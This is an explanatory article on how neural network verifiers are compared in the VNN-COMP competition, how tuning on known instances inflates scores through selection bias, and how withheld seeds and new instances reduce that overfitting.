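# Benchmark tuning and overfitting in neural network verification

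## Neural network verification and how its tools are compared

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network satisfies a property for every input in a given set, or to find an input that violates it. Testing runs the network on only a sample of inputs, whereas a verifier reasons about the whole set at once. Researchers want such proofs because changing an input by an amount too small for a person to notice can completely change a network's output, and companies now build networks into systems such as aircraft and power grids.

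Since 2020, researchers have compared neural network verification tools in an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Developers can study many of the problems, or similar ones, before they submit a tool, and they adjust the tool accordingly, which is called tuning. A published score therefore reflects both the strength of the method and the work spent on tuning. Overfitting occurs when the gain from tuning does not carry over to new problems.

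### The verification problem

Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First three years of the international verification of neural networks competition (VNN-COMP)*, a review by the competition's organisers, give the standard definition. A network is a function N that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. A pre-condition describes the inputs of interest, a post-condition describes the acceptable outputs, and the verifier has to show that:

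for every input x, if x satisfies the pre-condition, then N(x) satisfies the post-condition.

CIFAR-100 is a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so an image classifier for CIFAR-100 takes 3,072 numbers as input. It returns 100 scores, one per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Local robustness is a property defined around one photograph that the network classifies correctly. The pre-condition covers every image in which no colour value differs from the original by more than a radius ε, and the post-condition requires the correct class to score higher than each of the other 99. With ε = 1/255, each colour value can stay the same or move one step up or down on the scale of an ordinary image file. That already allows up to 3 to the power 3,072 different images, which is too many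 to run the network on all of them.

Verifiers check whether some input x satisfies the pre-condition while N(x) violates the post-condition. Such an input is a counterexample; for the classifier, it is a slightly altered photograph that receives the wrong label. The answers "sat" (satisfiable) and "unsat" (unsatisfiable), which newcomers often confuse, come from SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical constraints has a solution. Here the constraints describe a counterexample, so "sat" means that one exists and the network violates the property, while "unsat" means that none exists, which proves the property.

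A sat answer is easy to check, since anyone can run the network on the claimed counterexample. An unsat answer covers the whole input set, so no single run can confirm it. The user has to rely on the verifier's soundness, the guarantee that it never reports a false property as proven.

Many verifiers begin with an adversarial attack, a quick search that changes the input step by step in the direction that most reduces the correct class's lead. Its settings include the number of steps and restarts. On some benchmarks, the attack is enough to solve all the sat cases. In the experiments of *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), the attack built into the verifier α,β-CROWN found every counterexample on four image benchmarks before the slower stages began. A failed attack does not prove that no counterexample exists, so the remaining cases require one of the methods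 below.

### How verifiers work and which settings they expose

A classifier with a single pixel is enough to show the main methods. Let x be the change to that pixel, scaled so that it runs from −1 to 1, and suppose that the lead of the correct class over its only rival is

m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

ReLU is the most common building block of the networks in these benchmarks. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The property holds if m(x) stays above zero. Here the two ReLU terms always add up to |x|, so m(x) never falls below 0.5 and the property is true. A real network has thousands of such terms, so nobody can tell whether a property holds just by looking at the formula.

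**Bound propagation** computes limits on the values inside the network, layer by layer. The crudest version uses intervals. Each ReLU term above lies between 0 and 1, and an interval calculation treats both terms as if they could reach 1 at the same time, so it shows only that m(x) is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. That bound is correct but too loose to rule out a negative lead. Linear bound propagation, the basis of the CROWN family of methods, instead bounds each term with a straight line in x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives 1, so m(x) is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which completes the proof.

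The settings of this method determine which lines the verifier uses and how long it spends improving them. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. The variant α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent, and developers choose the number of steps and the step size. For S-shaped functions, the setting is the point where the line touches the curve. CROWN normally finds this point by binary search, but *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) used SMAC, a general program for tuning other programs, to look for points that give tighter bounds. A poor choice of settings makes verification slower or the bounds looser, but the bounds remain valid.

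Verifiers use **branch and bound** when the bounds are inconclusive, splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. If the verifier splits the example at x = 0, even the crude interval method succeeds. For positive x, the second ReLU term is exactly 0, the first is at most 1, and m(x) is at least 0.5. The negative half works the same way. In a larger network, the verifier can split the range of an input or split on whether a particular ReLU is active. Each undecided case needs a further split, and Brix and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the depth of splitting. Graphics processors (GPUs) reduce the running time by processing many cases at once. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands at the same time.

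Developers choose whether to split inputs or neurons, and which branching rule to use for picking the next split. They also set the batch size (the number of cases the GPU handles together) and how much computation goes into the bounds for each case. These choices interact, since tighter bounds reduce the number of splits but make every case slower. A batch size that suits a small network can exhaust the memory on a large one.

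**Mixed-integer programming (MIP)** describes the network exactly, using a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU whose sign is undecided. Suppose that the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, and call its output h. The encoding has a variable a, which can only be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0, the two cases of the ReLU. A general-purpose solver such as Gurobi then searches for the smallest possible lead. With n undecided ReLUs there are up to 2 to the power n combinations, so the exact method suits small networks or small parts of large ones. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) reports that α,β-CROWN used MIP to tighten the bounds of as many neurons as the time budget allowed, used α-CROWN for the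 others, and then ran branch and bound. Its settings include the largest network size for which it uses MIP and the time MIP may take. Under a limit of 100 seconds, a tool that uses 60 of them for MIP has at most 40 left for everything else.

A configuration is one complete choice of all these settings. The number of configurations grows quickly with the number of settings, and five settings with four values each allow 1,024. Brix and colleagues report that many of the most successful tools contain a portfolio of solving modes. They also report that performance can vary significantly with the choice, which is hard to make without in-depth knowledge of the tool.

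### VNN-COMP: instances, benchmarks and time limits

In the first competition, in 2020, teams ran their tools on their own computers, which had 4 to 40 processors. Brix and colleagues say those results are not comparable. Since 2021 the organisers have run the tools themselves on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. They also standardised the file formats, ONNX for the network and VNN-LIB for the property, so that every tool can read every problem.

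The VNN-LIB format was at first defined loosely enough to cause problems. Daggitt (2026) points out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 had no precise syntax or type system, and that each team wrote its own reader for it. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar. In 2026, every benchmark in the competition's main track came with a version in the new format (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

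The 2026 rules define an instance as a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances. For example, the benchmark cifar100_2024 has two image classifiers with 100 photographs each, which makes 200 instances. Each instance has a limit of 100 seconds, so the limits add up to about five and a half hours. The organisers' system stops any tool that has not answered when the limit expires.

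Developers work with some of these problems for weeks. The schedule in the 2026 VNN-COMP call for participation set deadlines of 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for final tool scripts. Known instances are those that developers can see and run before they submit their tool. Held-out instances are those that the organisers withhold, or do not generate, until the tools are final. To make held-out instances possible, the organisers ask benchmark proposers on the VNN-COMP website for a script that generates instances from a random seed.

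### How VNN-COMP 2026 turned answers into a ranking

A tool gained 10 points for a correct answer, whether sat or unsat, and lost 150 for a wrong one. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" scored 0. Guessing therefore raised a tool's expected score only if the guess had more than a 93.75% chance of being right.

Nobody knows the true answer to most instances in advance, so the organisers required a tool that reported a violation to supply a counterexample, which they checked by running the network on it. A counterexample that met the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still received full points, but the organisers did not use it to penalise another tool's unsat answer. A false unsat could go unpenalised if no tool found a valid counterexample.

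For each benchmark, the organisers added up each tool's points and scaled the totals so that the best tool received 100. Tools with a negative total were listed with a score of 0. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, so every benchmark has the same weight regardless of its size. Faster answers earned no extra points, so tuning for speed could raise a score only where it brought an instance under the time limit.

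A small example shows how much a single instance can matter. Tools A and B compete on two benchmarks, one with 200 instances and one with 12, and neither gives a wrong answer.

| | Solved, 200-instance benchmark | Score | Solved, 12-instance benchmark | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 160 | 100.0 | 11 | 91.7 | 191.7 |
| Tool B | 158 | 98.8 | 12 | 100.0 | 198.8 |
| Tool A after tuning | 160 | 100.0 | 12 | 100.0 | 200.0 |

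Tool A loses even though it solves more instances overall, 171 against 170. It would win if its developers found a configuration that solves the one missing instance, because that instance is worth more than 8 points, while two extra instances on the large benchmark are worth only 1.25.

The 2026 main track contained one benchmark with 12 instances and another with 1,080. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won the track with 2,344.0 points and a tool called Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN solved 36 instances and Vibecheck solved 22. That 14-instance difference gave α,β-CROWN a 38.9-point advantage, more than half of its final lead. Wrong answers can affect scores just as much. On soundnessbench_2026, α,β-CROWN solved 59 of 60 instances but lost 150 points for one incorrect result, so Vibecheck won that benchmark with 53 points.

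### Tuning, adaptation and overfitting

The organisers set up the competition partly because the way researchers publish makes it difficult to compare tools fairly. Dozens of papers on verification appear every year, and Brix and colleagues observe that many of them propose a new method together with new benchmarks. Researchers may then spend more time tuning their own method to those benchmarks than tuning rival methods. A shared competition helps because each team prepares its own tool for the same problems.

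The competition allows teams that enter tools to propose benchmarks as well. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 main track, one of them with outside collaborators. This is a reason for caution but not evidence of an unfair advantage, and the team's tool did not place first on three of the seven.

Tuning here means choosing a configuration or changing the code by looking at results on particular instances. Much of it is sensible. For example, a developer might see that both networks in cifar100_2024 are too large for MIP and switch that mode off. This choice is based on the size of the networks, so it also applies to any photograph that the organisers might add. A company that needs to verify one classifier on thousands of photographs would do the same.

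Suppose instead that photograph 37 takes 104 seconds under the default branching rule and 97 seconds under another, so the developer adopts the second rule. The score rises by one instance. Nobody knows yet whether the new rule is better on other photographs. The developer has not cheated and may well believe the tool has improved.

Measuring performance on held-out instances can distinguish adaptation from overfitting, which the intentions behind the tuning cannot do. Suppose the default configuration solves 120 of 200 known instances and the tuned one solves 140. On 200 held-out instances of the same kind, the default again solves 120, but the tuned configuration solves 132. Of the 20 extra instances solved in the known set, 12 reflect a real improvement for this kind of problem, and the other 8 reflect overfitting because that part of the gain did not carry over.

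The result depends on what the held-out instances share with the known ones. New photographs for the same two classifiers can reveal that a setting suits only the old photographs, but not that it suits only those two classifiers. According to Brix and colleagues, the first three VNN-COMP competitions deliberately let teams tune openly for each benchmark, and in effect for each network, so that they could show their tools' maximum performance. The resulting scores are informative for a user who has a similar network and an expert to tune the tool, but less so for someone who applies the tool to a new network with its default settings.

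The organisers acknowledge this limit in the same review, writing that some tools are so heavily optimised for one year's benchmarks that running them on another year's does not meaningfully measure progress. They suggested restricting tuning on some or all benchmarks, which would encourage developers to build tools that choose their own settings. They also suggested generating random networks as well as random properties. Ladner and colleagues still list reducing tool tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

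## Why choosing settings on known instances inflates a score

A developer who runs several configurations on the same instances and keeps the best one will usually overestimate how good it is. This happens even if the developer conducts every run honestly, because that configuration came first partly by luck with those particular instances.

### Why the best measured rate is too high

Let p be a configuration's true solve rate, the probability that it solves a new instance from the benchmark's generator within the time limit. A developer can't observe p directly, only the measured rate m, the share of n known instances that the configuration solves. If the developer chooses the configuration before seeing the instances, m may be above or below p, but it averages to p over many possible sets of instances.

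Now suppose that the developer tries K configurations and keeps the one with the highest measured rate. On any set of instances, the highest measured rate is at least as high as that of the truly best configuration. Its average is therefore at least as high as the best true rate, and no choice can have a true rate above that:

average of max(m₁, …, m_K) ≥ max(p₁, …, p_K) ≥ true rate of the chosen configuration.

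The winning configuration's measured rate is too high on average unless a truly best configuration comes first on every possible set of instances. In the smallest case, two configurations are tested on one instance, and each has an independent 60% chance of solving it. At least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%, so the better measured rate averages 84%, although both configurations have a true rate of 60%.

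Choosing settings on known instances inflates a score because the measurement is noisy. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) likewise argues that, in machine learning, a criterion for choosing between models needs low variance at least as much as it needs to be right on average, because selection favours models that score well partly by chance.

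### A worked example with 50 configurations

Suppose a developer tests K = 50 configurations on n = 100 known instances, and p = 0.60 for every configuration, so the developer has nothing to gain from the choice. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is the square root of 0.60 × 0.40 / 100, or about 4.9 percentage points. The measured rates roughly follow a normal distribution. According to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), the highest and lowest of 50 normal draws are 4.498 standard deviations apart on average. By symmetry, the highest is about 2.25 standard errors, or 11 points, above the mean. The chosen configuration therefore appears to solve about 71% of instances but will solve only about 60% of new ones.

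This outcome is normal. The standard deviation of the highest of 50 draws is about 0.46 standard errors, or 2.3 points, according to a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. So most developers in this position would see a best rate between 69% and 73%.

The calculation treats the configurations as independent, which is unrealistic. Configurations of one tool share most of their code and tend to solve the same easy instances and fail on the same hard ones. Suppose the outcomes of any two configurations have a correlation of 0.8. At p = 0.60, they then agree on about 90% of instances, compared with 52% under independence. An error common to all 50 configurations accounts for 80% of the variance in each measured rate, and an error specific to each configuration accounts for the other 20%. The common error moves all the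 rates up or down together, so it does not affect which configuration scores highest. Only the specific error inflates the highest score, so the inflation shrinks from 11 points by a factor of √0.2, to about 5. The chosen configuration appears to solve 65%.

| Configurations tried | Average inflation, independent outcomes | Average inflation, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |
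| 10 | 7.5 points | 3.4 points |
| 50 | 11.0 points | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 12.3 points | 5.5 points |

The value 0.8 is an assumption, and the true figure will differ between tools. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured a comparable figure for 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.6, which would put the inflation in the example at 7 points. Two configurations that differ only in a step size are probably more alike than two separately designed classifiers, but configurations that use different solving modes may not be.

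Inflation depends more on the number of instances than on the number of configurations. Doubling the configurations from 50 to 100 adds little inflation, while cutting the instances to a quarter doubles every figure in the table. In VNN-COMP 2026, the image benchmark vggnet16_2022 had 18 instances and the text benchmark safenlp_2024 had 1,080. With 50 independent configurations that all have a true rate of 0.60, the inflation would be about 25 points on the first and about 3 on the second. Because the competition weights all benchmarks equally, lucky choices raise the overall score most on small benchmarks.

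Configurations usually differ in merit as well. Suppose their true solve rates vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the measurement errors are independent with about the same standard deviation. The best of 50 configurations then appears to solve about 76% of instances, but its true rate averages about 68%, so tuning appears to have helped twice as much as it did. The developer is right to choose the winner, but its winning score overestimates how well it will perform.

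### A guarantee instead of an average

A developer may prefer a limit that the inflation will rarely exceed. Hoeffding's inequality gives one for a single configuration chosen in advance: the probability that m exceeds p by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). The union bound extends it to K configurations. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which here is K·exp(−2nε²). Setting this sum equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

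ε = sqrt(ln(K/δ) / (2n)).

For K = 50, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.19. With at least 95% probability, then, no measured rate exceeds its true rate by more than 19 percentage points. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on competition leaderboards, gives a version that also covers measured rates that are too low, which barely changes ε.

The limit is well above the average inflation of 11 points, partly because it has to cover unlucky cases. For 50 independent normal draws, the exact 95% limit is about 15 points. The rest of the gap arises because the two inequalities are so general. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible true rate and does not use the actual variance. The union bound adds the probabilities as if two configurations could never be lucky on the same instances, although similar configurations usually are. Mania and colleagues tightened the union bound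 by accounting for the similarity of classifiers. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the ordinary union bound allows 257,397 classifiers to be tested with at most a 5% risk that any measured accuracy is off by more than one point. Their version allows about four times as many. A benchmark with 100 instances cannot support such numbers, because the standard error of a single configuration is already 4.9 points.

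### How uneven tuning distorts a comparison

Suppose that every configuration of tools A and B has a true solve rate of 60%. A's developers try 50 configurations on the known instances and submit the best one, while B's developers submit their default. If the organisers score both tools on those same instances, A solves about 65%, assuming a correlation of 0.8, and B solves 60%. After VNN-COMP's scaling, A receives 100 points and B about 92. Over nine benchmarks, this gap would add up to more than the 65.4 points that separated first and second place in 2026.

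The ranking can even reverse. If B's default settings have a true rate of 63%, B is the better tool but still ranks below A, whose apparent rate is 65%.

Giving each team the same number of trials would not make the comparison fair. A tool with several very different solving modes has less correlated configurations than a tool with one mode and a few numerical settings, so 50 trials inflate the first tool's score more.

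### What new instances repair and what they leave

The bias disappears if the organisers draw new instances after the developers have fixed their configurations. The choice then cannot depend on luck with the scored instances, so the measured rate averages out to the true rate. This holds however many configurations the developers tried and however they chose among them. In the example, A's rate falls back to 60%, the same as B's. The order is essential, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants chose their tool parameters before the final test sets became public.

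New instances do not remove sampling noise. A tool with a true rate of 60% can easily solve 55 or 65 of the next 100 instances. Comparing tools on the same instances helps, because some of the noise affects both. If the outcomes of two such tools have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 6.9 if the outcomes were independent. Even then, a lead of three instances out of 100 is weak evidence that one tool is better. Blum and Hardt use a paired test, based on the difference in each case, to judge whether one submission really beats another.

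A limit that is harder to overcome arises when instances share networks, because new photographs give little information about other networks. In 2026, all 200 instances of tinyimagenet_2024 used the same network. Suppose that a tool's solve rate varies between networks with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 photographs for each of two networks, the standard error of the estimated solve rate for networks of that kind is about 8 points, and it stays above 7 however many photographs the organisers add. If they spread the same 200 instances over 100 networks, it falls to about 3.5. The benchmarks metaroom_2023 and sat_relu came close to this arrangement, each with 100 networks for 100 instances.

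### Three levels of overfitting

A tool can overfit to individual instances, to a benchmark's networks and property type, or to the whole suite of benchmarks. Exposing each one requires a different kind of new problem.

In the extreme case, a tool recognises each known instance's file and prints an answer that its developers computed beforehand, with a stored counterexample if the answer is sat. It would solve every known instance but no new ones. A milder version stores the best configuration for each known instance. If each configuration independently solves an instance with probability p = 0.60, five configurations are enough to solve about 99% of the known instances, because all five fail on the same instance only about 1% of the time. The tool has no stored configuration for new instances, so it solves only 60% of them. Testing the tool on the same networks with new photographs reveals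 both methods.

Other settings suit only the benchmark's networks or its type of property, such as a batch size that just fits a particular network into GPU memory, or a division of the time limit that works because MIP tightens one network's bounds quickly. Such a gain carries over to every new photograph, so organisers must use other networks to find out whether it extends further, such as ones retrained from a different random start or with more layers.

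Overfitting to the suite develops over years, even without deliberate tuning. Developers implement the layer types that appear in the benchmarks, speed up the steps that take the most time there, and drop ideas that do not help. A tool can then do well on new instances and new networks in every existing benchmark but still perform poorly in an application that the suite leaves out. This can be detected only with benchmarks that developers have not worked with.

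The selection bias described above applies at each level, with a smaller sample each time. At the network level, n is the number of networks, which may be one or two. At the suite level, n is the number of benchmarks, which was 24 in the 2026 main track.

### Repeated use of one test set

The calculations so far assume that the developer chooses all K configurations before running any of them. Developers normally run one and use the results to decide what to try next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) calls this adaptive analysis and gives the tuning of settings as a prominent example. The union bound then has to cover every configuration the developer might have reached, including those that different results would have suggested. A score on n instances can take n + 1 values, so after k rounds there are up to (n + 1)^(k − 1)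 possible configurations. For 100 instances and 50 rounds, the limit in the formula exceeds 100 points and so guarantees nothing.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, show that the danger is real and not just a weakness of the mathematics. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and one of two labels chosen at random, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. They used half of the points for training and the other half as a holdout, a test set kept apart for checking results. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in both halves and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy was above 63% on the same holdout but 50% on new data.

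One remedy, Thresholdout, places a program between the analyst and the holdout. For each question, the program compares the result on the training data with the result on the holdout. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. The program can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of questions on which the analyst has overfitted grows no faster than the square of that size.

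Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions in which participants repeatedly submit predictions and see a score on hidden data. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one, so participants can't exploit small fluctuations. With k submissions and n hidden test points, the worst-case error grows roughly as the cube root of log(k)/n, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error can be proportional to √(k/n). In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden labels, the attacker submitted random guesses, kept those that scored better than chance, and took a majority vote among them. On the ordinary leaderboard, the result appeared to beat chance by a growing margin, although it was no better than chance. The Ladder's score stayed close to the true one. The protection weakens if participants open extra accounts. *Toward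 a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test points needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Real participants rarely behave like the attacker. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. They suggest that people who keep a change only when it clearly beats their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder. Mania and colleagues offer a further explanation, that the models are similar to one another. They cite replications in which new test sets for well-known image collections showed little or no overfitting of this kind.

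Neither result gives much reassurance about known instances in verification, because developers see far more than a score. After one run on 100 instances, they know which ones the tool solved, and there are 2 to the power 100 possible patterns. By the counting argument in Dwork and colleagues' longer paper, seeing that pattern once raises the 95% limit for the next configuration to about 60 points. Developers can also open the files, so they could even have the tool look up stored answers. Thresholdout and the Ladder cannot help with instances that are already public, and they suit hidden test sets with thousands of examples better than benchmarks with a hundred.

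In a blog post titled *The reusable holdout*, like the journal article, Hardt (2015) warns that a company's internal performance benchmark can become unreliable in the same way if engineers keep using it to choose improvements. Dwork and colleagues write that fresh data was the only known safe remedy before theirs, and that it is very costly when each data point comes from a new experiment. An instance generator can easily produce new instances, but running tools on them still takes computing time, which VNN-COMP limits to six hours per benchmark for each tool.

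### Hooker's case against competitive testing

In *Testing Heuristics: We Have It All Wrong*, Hooker (1995) objected to races between algorithms altogether, and one of his main reasons was that it is hard to tune them fairly. If researchers adjust their own code to the test problems, nobody can say how much they would have to adjust a rival's code to make the comparison fair. Asking everyone to use neutral default settings does not solve this, because no developer will choose defaults that do badly on the accepted benchmarks.

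Hooker also argued that publication selects for benchmarks and algorithms that suit each other. Test problems usually enter the literature in papers that introduce an algorithm, and such papers appear only if the algorithm does well on those problems. Later algorithms with different strengths then do poorly on the accepted problems and go unpublished, until "problems begin to design algorithms". Algorithms can therefore overfit to a benchmark suite even if no one tunes their settings.

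Hooker considers a race's most damaging fault to be that it shows which program is faster but not why, since the programs differ in many ways at once. Hooker instead proposes controlled experiments that change one feature and keep the rest fixed. The paper's example is branching rules in satisfiability solvers, which resemble those in neural network verifiers. One hypothesis was that good rules lead to subproblems that are likely to have a solution, and another was that they make the subproblems simpler. Hooker and a co-author tested different rules in the same plain program. The results contradicted the first hypothesis and agreed with the second, although the program was slower than the best published ones. Such experiments avoid the question of how much tuning is fair, because the settings are among the things under study.

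VNN-COMP 2026 supports a good part of this criticism. Ladner and colleagues report that a benchmark entered the main track if at least half of the participating tools' teams voted for it, so the teams helped choose the benchmarks used to test their own tools. Every other proposal received at least one vote and counted in a separate extended track, so all the benchmarks were scored, which limits the damage. The ranking also doesn't explain why a tool did badly. Agate, a new tool, finished last, and its developer attributes part of the poor result to a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. Its rank is therefore weak evidence about its method. However, the developer has since fixed the bug and improved the tests that should catch such errors, a benefit that a controlled experiment on branching rules would not have provided.

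The evidence gives less support to Hooker's worry that established programs, refined over years, shut out newcomers. Vibecheck, the runner-up, took two months to build, mostly with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. NeuralSAT came fourth, and its developers say that it needs no parameter tuning. These cases show that a verifier can place high without years of polishing or tuning for each benchmark, though tuning may still help. But Vibecheck combined many techniques that others had already developed, and its team included Stanley Bak, an experienced developer of verifiers, so its success is not evidence that an unfamiliar approach would be judged fairly.

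SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool entered by Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition report's two lead authors, is a step towards controlled comparison. It runs an attack and then computes bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN, without any branch and bound. It came ninth of 13 tools. Benchmarks that it nearly solves are too easy to separate stronger tools. It uses the same bounding library as α,β-CROWN, so differences in that library cannot explain a gap between their scores. However, comparing the two tools does not separate the effects of branch and bound, MIP, extra constraints that tighten the bounds, and the choice of settings.

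Hooker conceded that organised challenges had done the field a lot of good, and accepted benchmarks for judging finished products. Neural network verification has users who need that judgement, and new instances make it more reliable. Hooker's warning that random problems generally do not resemble real ones applies only partly here. A generator that samples new photographs for a real classifier keeps the problem realistic, but one that creates random networks may not. To show that a new branching rule is better, however, researchers need to run the same verifier with the old rule and the new one, changing nothing else, on instances that played no part in choosing the new rule.

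## How random instance generators and withheld seeds work

An instance generator is a script that makes random choices, such as which photographs to use, and writes the resulting instances to files. The script calculates these choices from a starting number called the seed. Changing the seed changes the instances, but anyone who runs the script with the same seed gets the same ones. Organisers can therefore publish the script and withhold only the seed, so that developers know what kind of problem to expect but not the specific instances.

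### From a known seed to the scored run

A competition that withholds seeds works as follows:

1. A proposer submits the networks and a generator that takes a seed.
2. The organisers release the instances that the generator produces from one known seed.
3. Teams run their tools on these instances, tune them and submit a final version.
4. The organisers draw a new seed and generate the scored instances.
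5. The organisers run every tool on the same scored instances.

Teams must not be able to change their tools once the new seed exists. Since 2022, each team has submitted a commit hash, which identifies one exact version of its software. Brix and colleagues describe a web system that takes this hash, starts a rented Amazon machine, installs that version and runs it. Teams could use the system as often as needed before the deadline, and in 2022 a laboratory at ETH Zurich paid for the machines. In 2026 the organisers published the system's code, so teams can run a copy on their own servers. This helps them submit tools that work, but it also makes it easy to test hundreds of configurations on the known instances, so a new seed matters more.

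The seed also has to come from a large range. If a generator accepted only seeds from 1 to 100, a team could produce all 100 possible test sets and tune on every one.

VNN-COMP's reports do not specify who draws the seed or on what day, and the rules sections for 2021, 2022, 2025 and 2026 do not mention seeds. The evaluation chairs seem most likely to draw it, since they are responsible for running the tools. The competition's home page, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, lists four chairs for 2026, three of whom also entered tools. Tobias Ladner and Lukas Koller belong to the CORA team, which came sixth, and Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple, which came ninth. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone misused a seed, but a written rule would remove the doubt with little effort. For instance, the organisers could announce that the seed will be the result of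 a named public lottery draw after the deadline, which no team could know when it submits its tool.

Late bug fixes can undo the protection. Once a team has seen its results on the scored instances, any change to the tool may be a response to them. In 2021 the organisers installed the tools by hand after the deadline, often had to fix problems together with the teams, and then sent the teams their results for review. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, this sometimes meant running a benchmark again so that the results matched what the teams expected. The report does not explain what a team was allowed to change between runs. Changing an internal time limit at that stage would be tuning on the test set, though installing a missing software library would be harmless.

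Two later cases suggest a stricter practice. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) reports that α,β-CROWN was penalised on an instance it had answered correctly, because the submitted version did not save its counterexample. The team fixed this only in a later version. In 2026 the organisers likewise counted Agate's invalid counterexamples as errors, despite the later fix.

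Organisers who want to allow repairs could draw another seed and run all the tools again, so that the repaired versions are also tested on unfamiliar instances. A second run of all 13 tools could cost almost $6,000 at the 2022 price of about three dollars an hour, because the time limits of the 30 benchmarks in 2026 add up to 147.5 hours for each tool.

### Inside a generator

The following pseudocode shows a generator for the local robustness of an image classifier.

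```
generate(seed, network, test_images, n, radius, time_limit):
    start the random number generator from seed
    shuffle test_images
    count = 0
    for each image x with correct class c in test_images:
        if network(x) does not give class c:
            skip this image
        write a property file that describes a counterexample:
            every colour value lies within radius of its value in x
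            some class other than c scores at least as high as c
        add (network, property file, time_limit) to the instance list
        count = count + 1
        if count = n:
            stop
```

The script discards misclassified images because they make trivial instances. The unchanged image already violates the property, so a verifier only has to run the network once to find a counterexample. The property file describes a counterexample, not the desired behaviour, which is why its second condition may look reversed.

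The number of images that the script has to try depends on the classifier's accuracy. A network that entered the competition in 2022 and now belongs to cifar100_2024 classifies 54.57% of its test images correctly, according to Müller and colleagues, so a generator would have to try about 183 images to collect 100 instances. The cifar2020 benchmark took the first 100 images of the test set instead of choosing images at random, and dropped the misclassified ones.

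The proposer also has to choose n and the time limit so that the whole benchmark fits into six hours. In 2022, a team from ETH Zurich proposed a benchmark with 72 instances of five minutes each, which adds up to exactly six hours. The organisers do not always enforce the six-hour limit. In Ladner and colleagues' statistics for 2026, linearizenn_2024 totals 15 hours and ml4acopf_2024 totals 11.5.

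### The rule from 2020 to 2026

In 2020 there was no rule on random instances. The teams ran their tools on their own computers, so the organisers could not have withheld any scored instances from them.

When the organisers took over the runs in 2021, they encouraged proposers to supply a script that could generate new random instances for the final evaluation. Brix and colleagues say this was to prevent excessive tuning to specific instances. The script was optional, and the organisers scored the fixed benchmark ACAS Xu along with the others.

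Randomisation became mandatory in 2022. Müller and colleagues write in that year's report that participants chose their tool parameters before the final test sets became public, and Kaulen and colleagues say the same in the 2025 report. A benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers joined the competition in 2023 with a public script for generating new property files. In 2024, the organisers introduced the two tracks and the vote that divides benchmarks between them.

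It is less clear whether the organisers still drew new instances in 2026. VNN-COMP still asked for seed-based generators on its home page, but the 2026 report no longer contains the statement about final test sets. Its abstract mentions only "tool parameters provided by the tool authors", a phrase that also appears in the 2021 report. The missing statement is weak evidence of a change, because the organisers may have copied older text. The conclusion of the 2026 report, for example, lists recent improvements in almost the same words as the 2022 conclusion.

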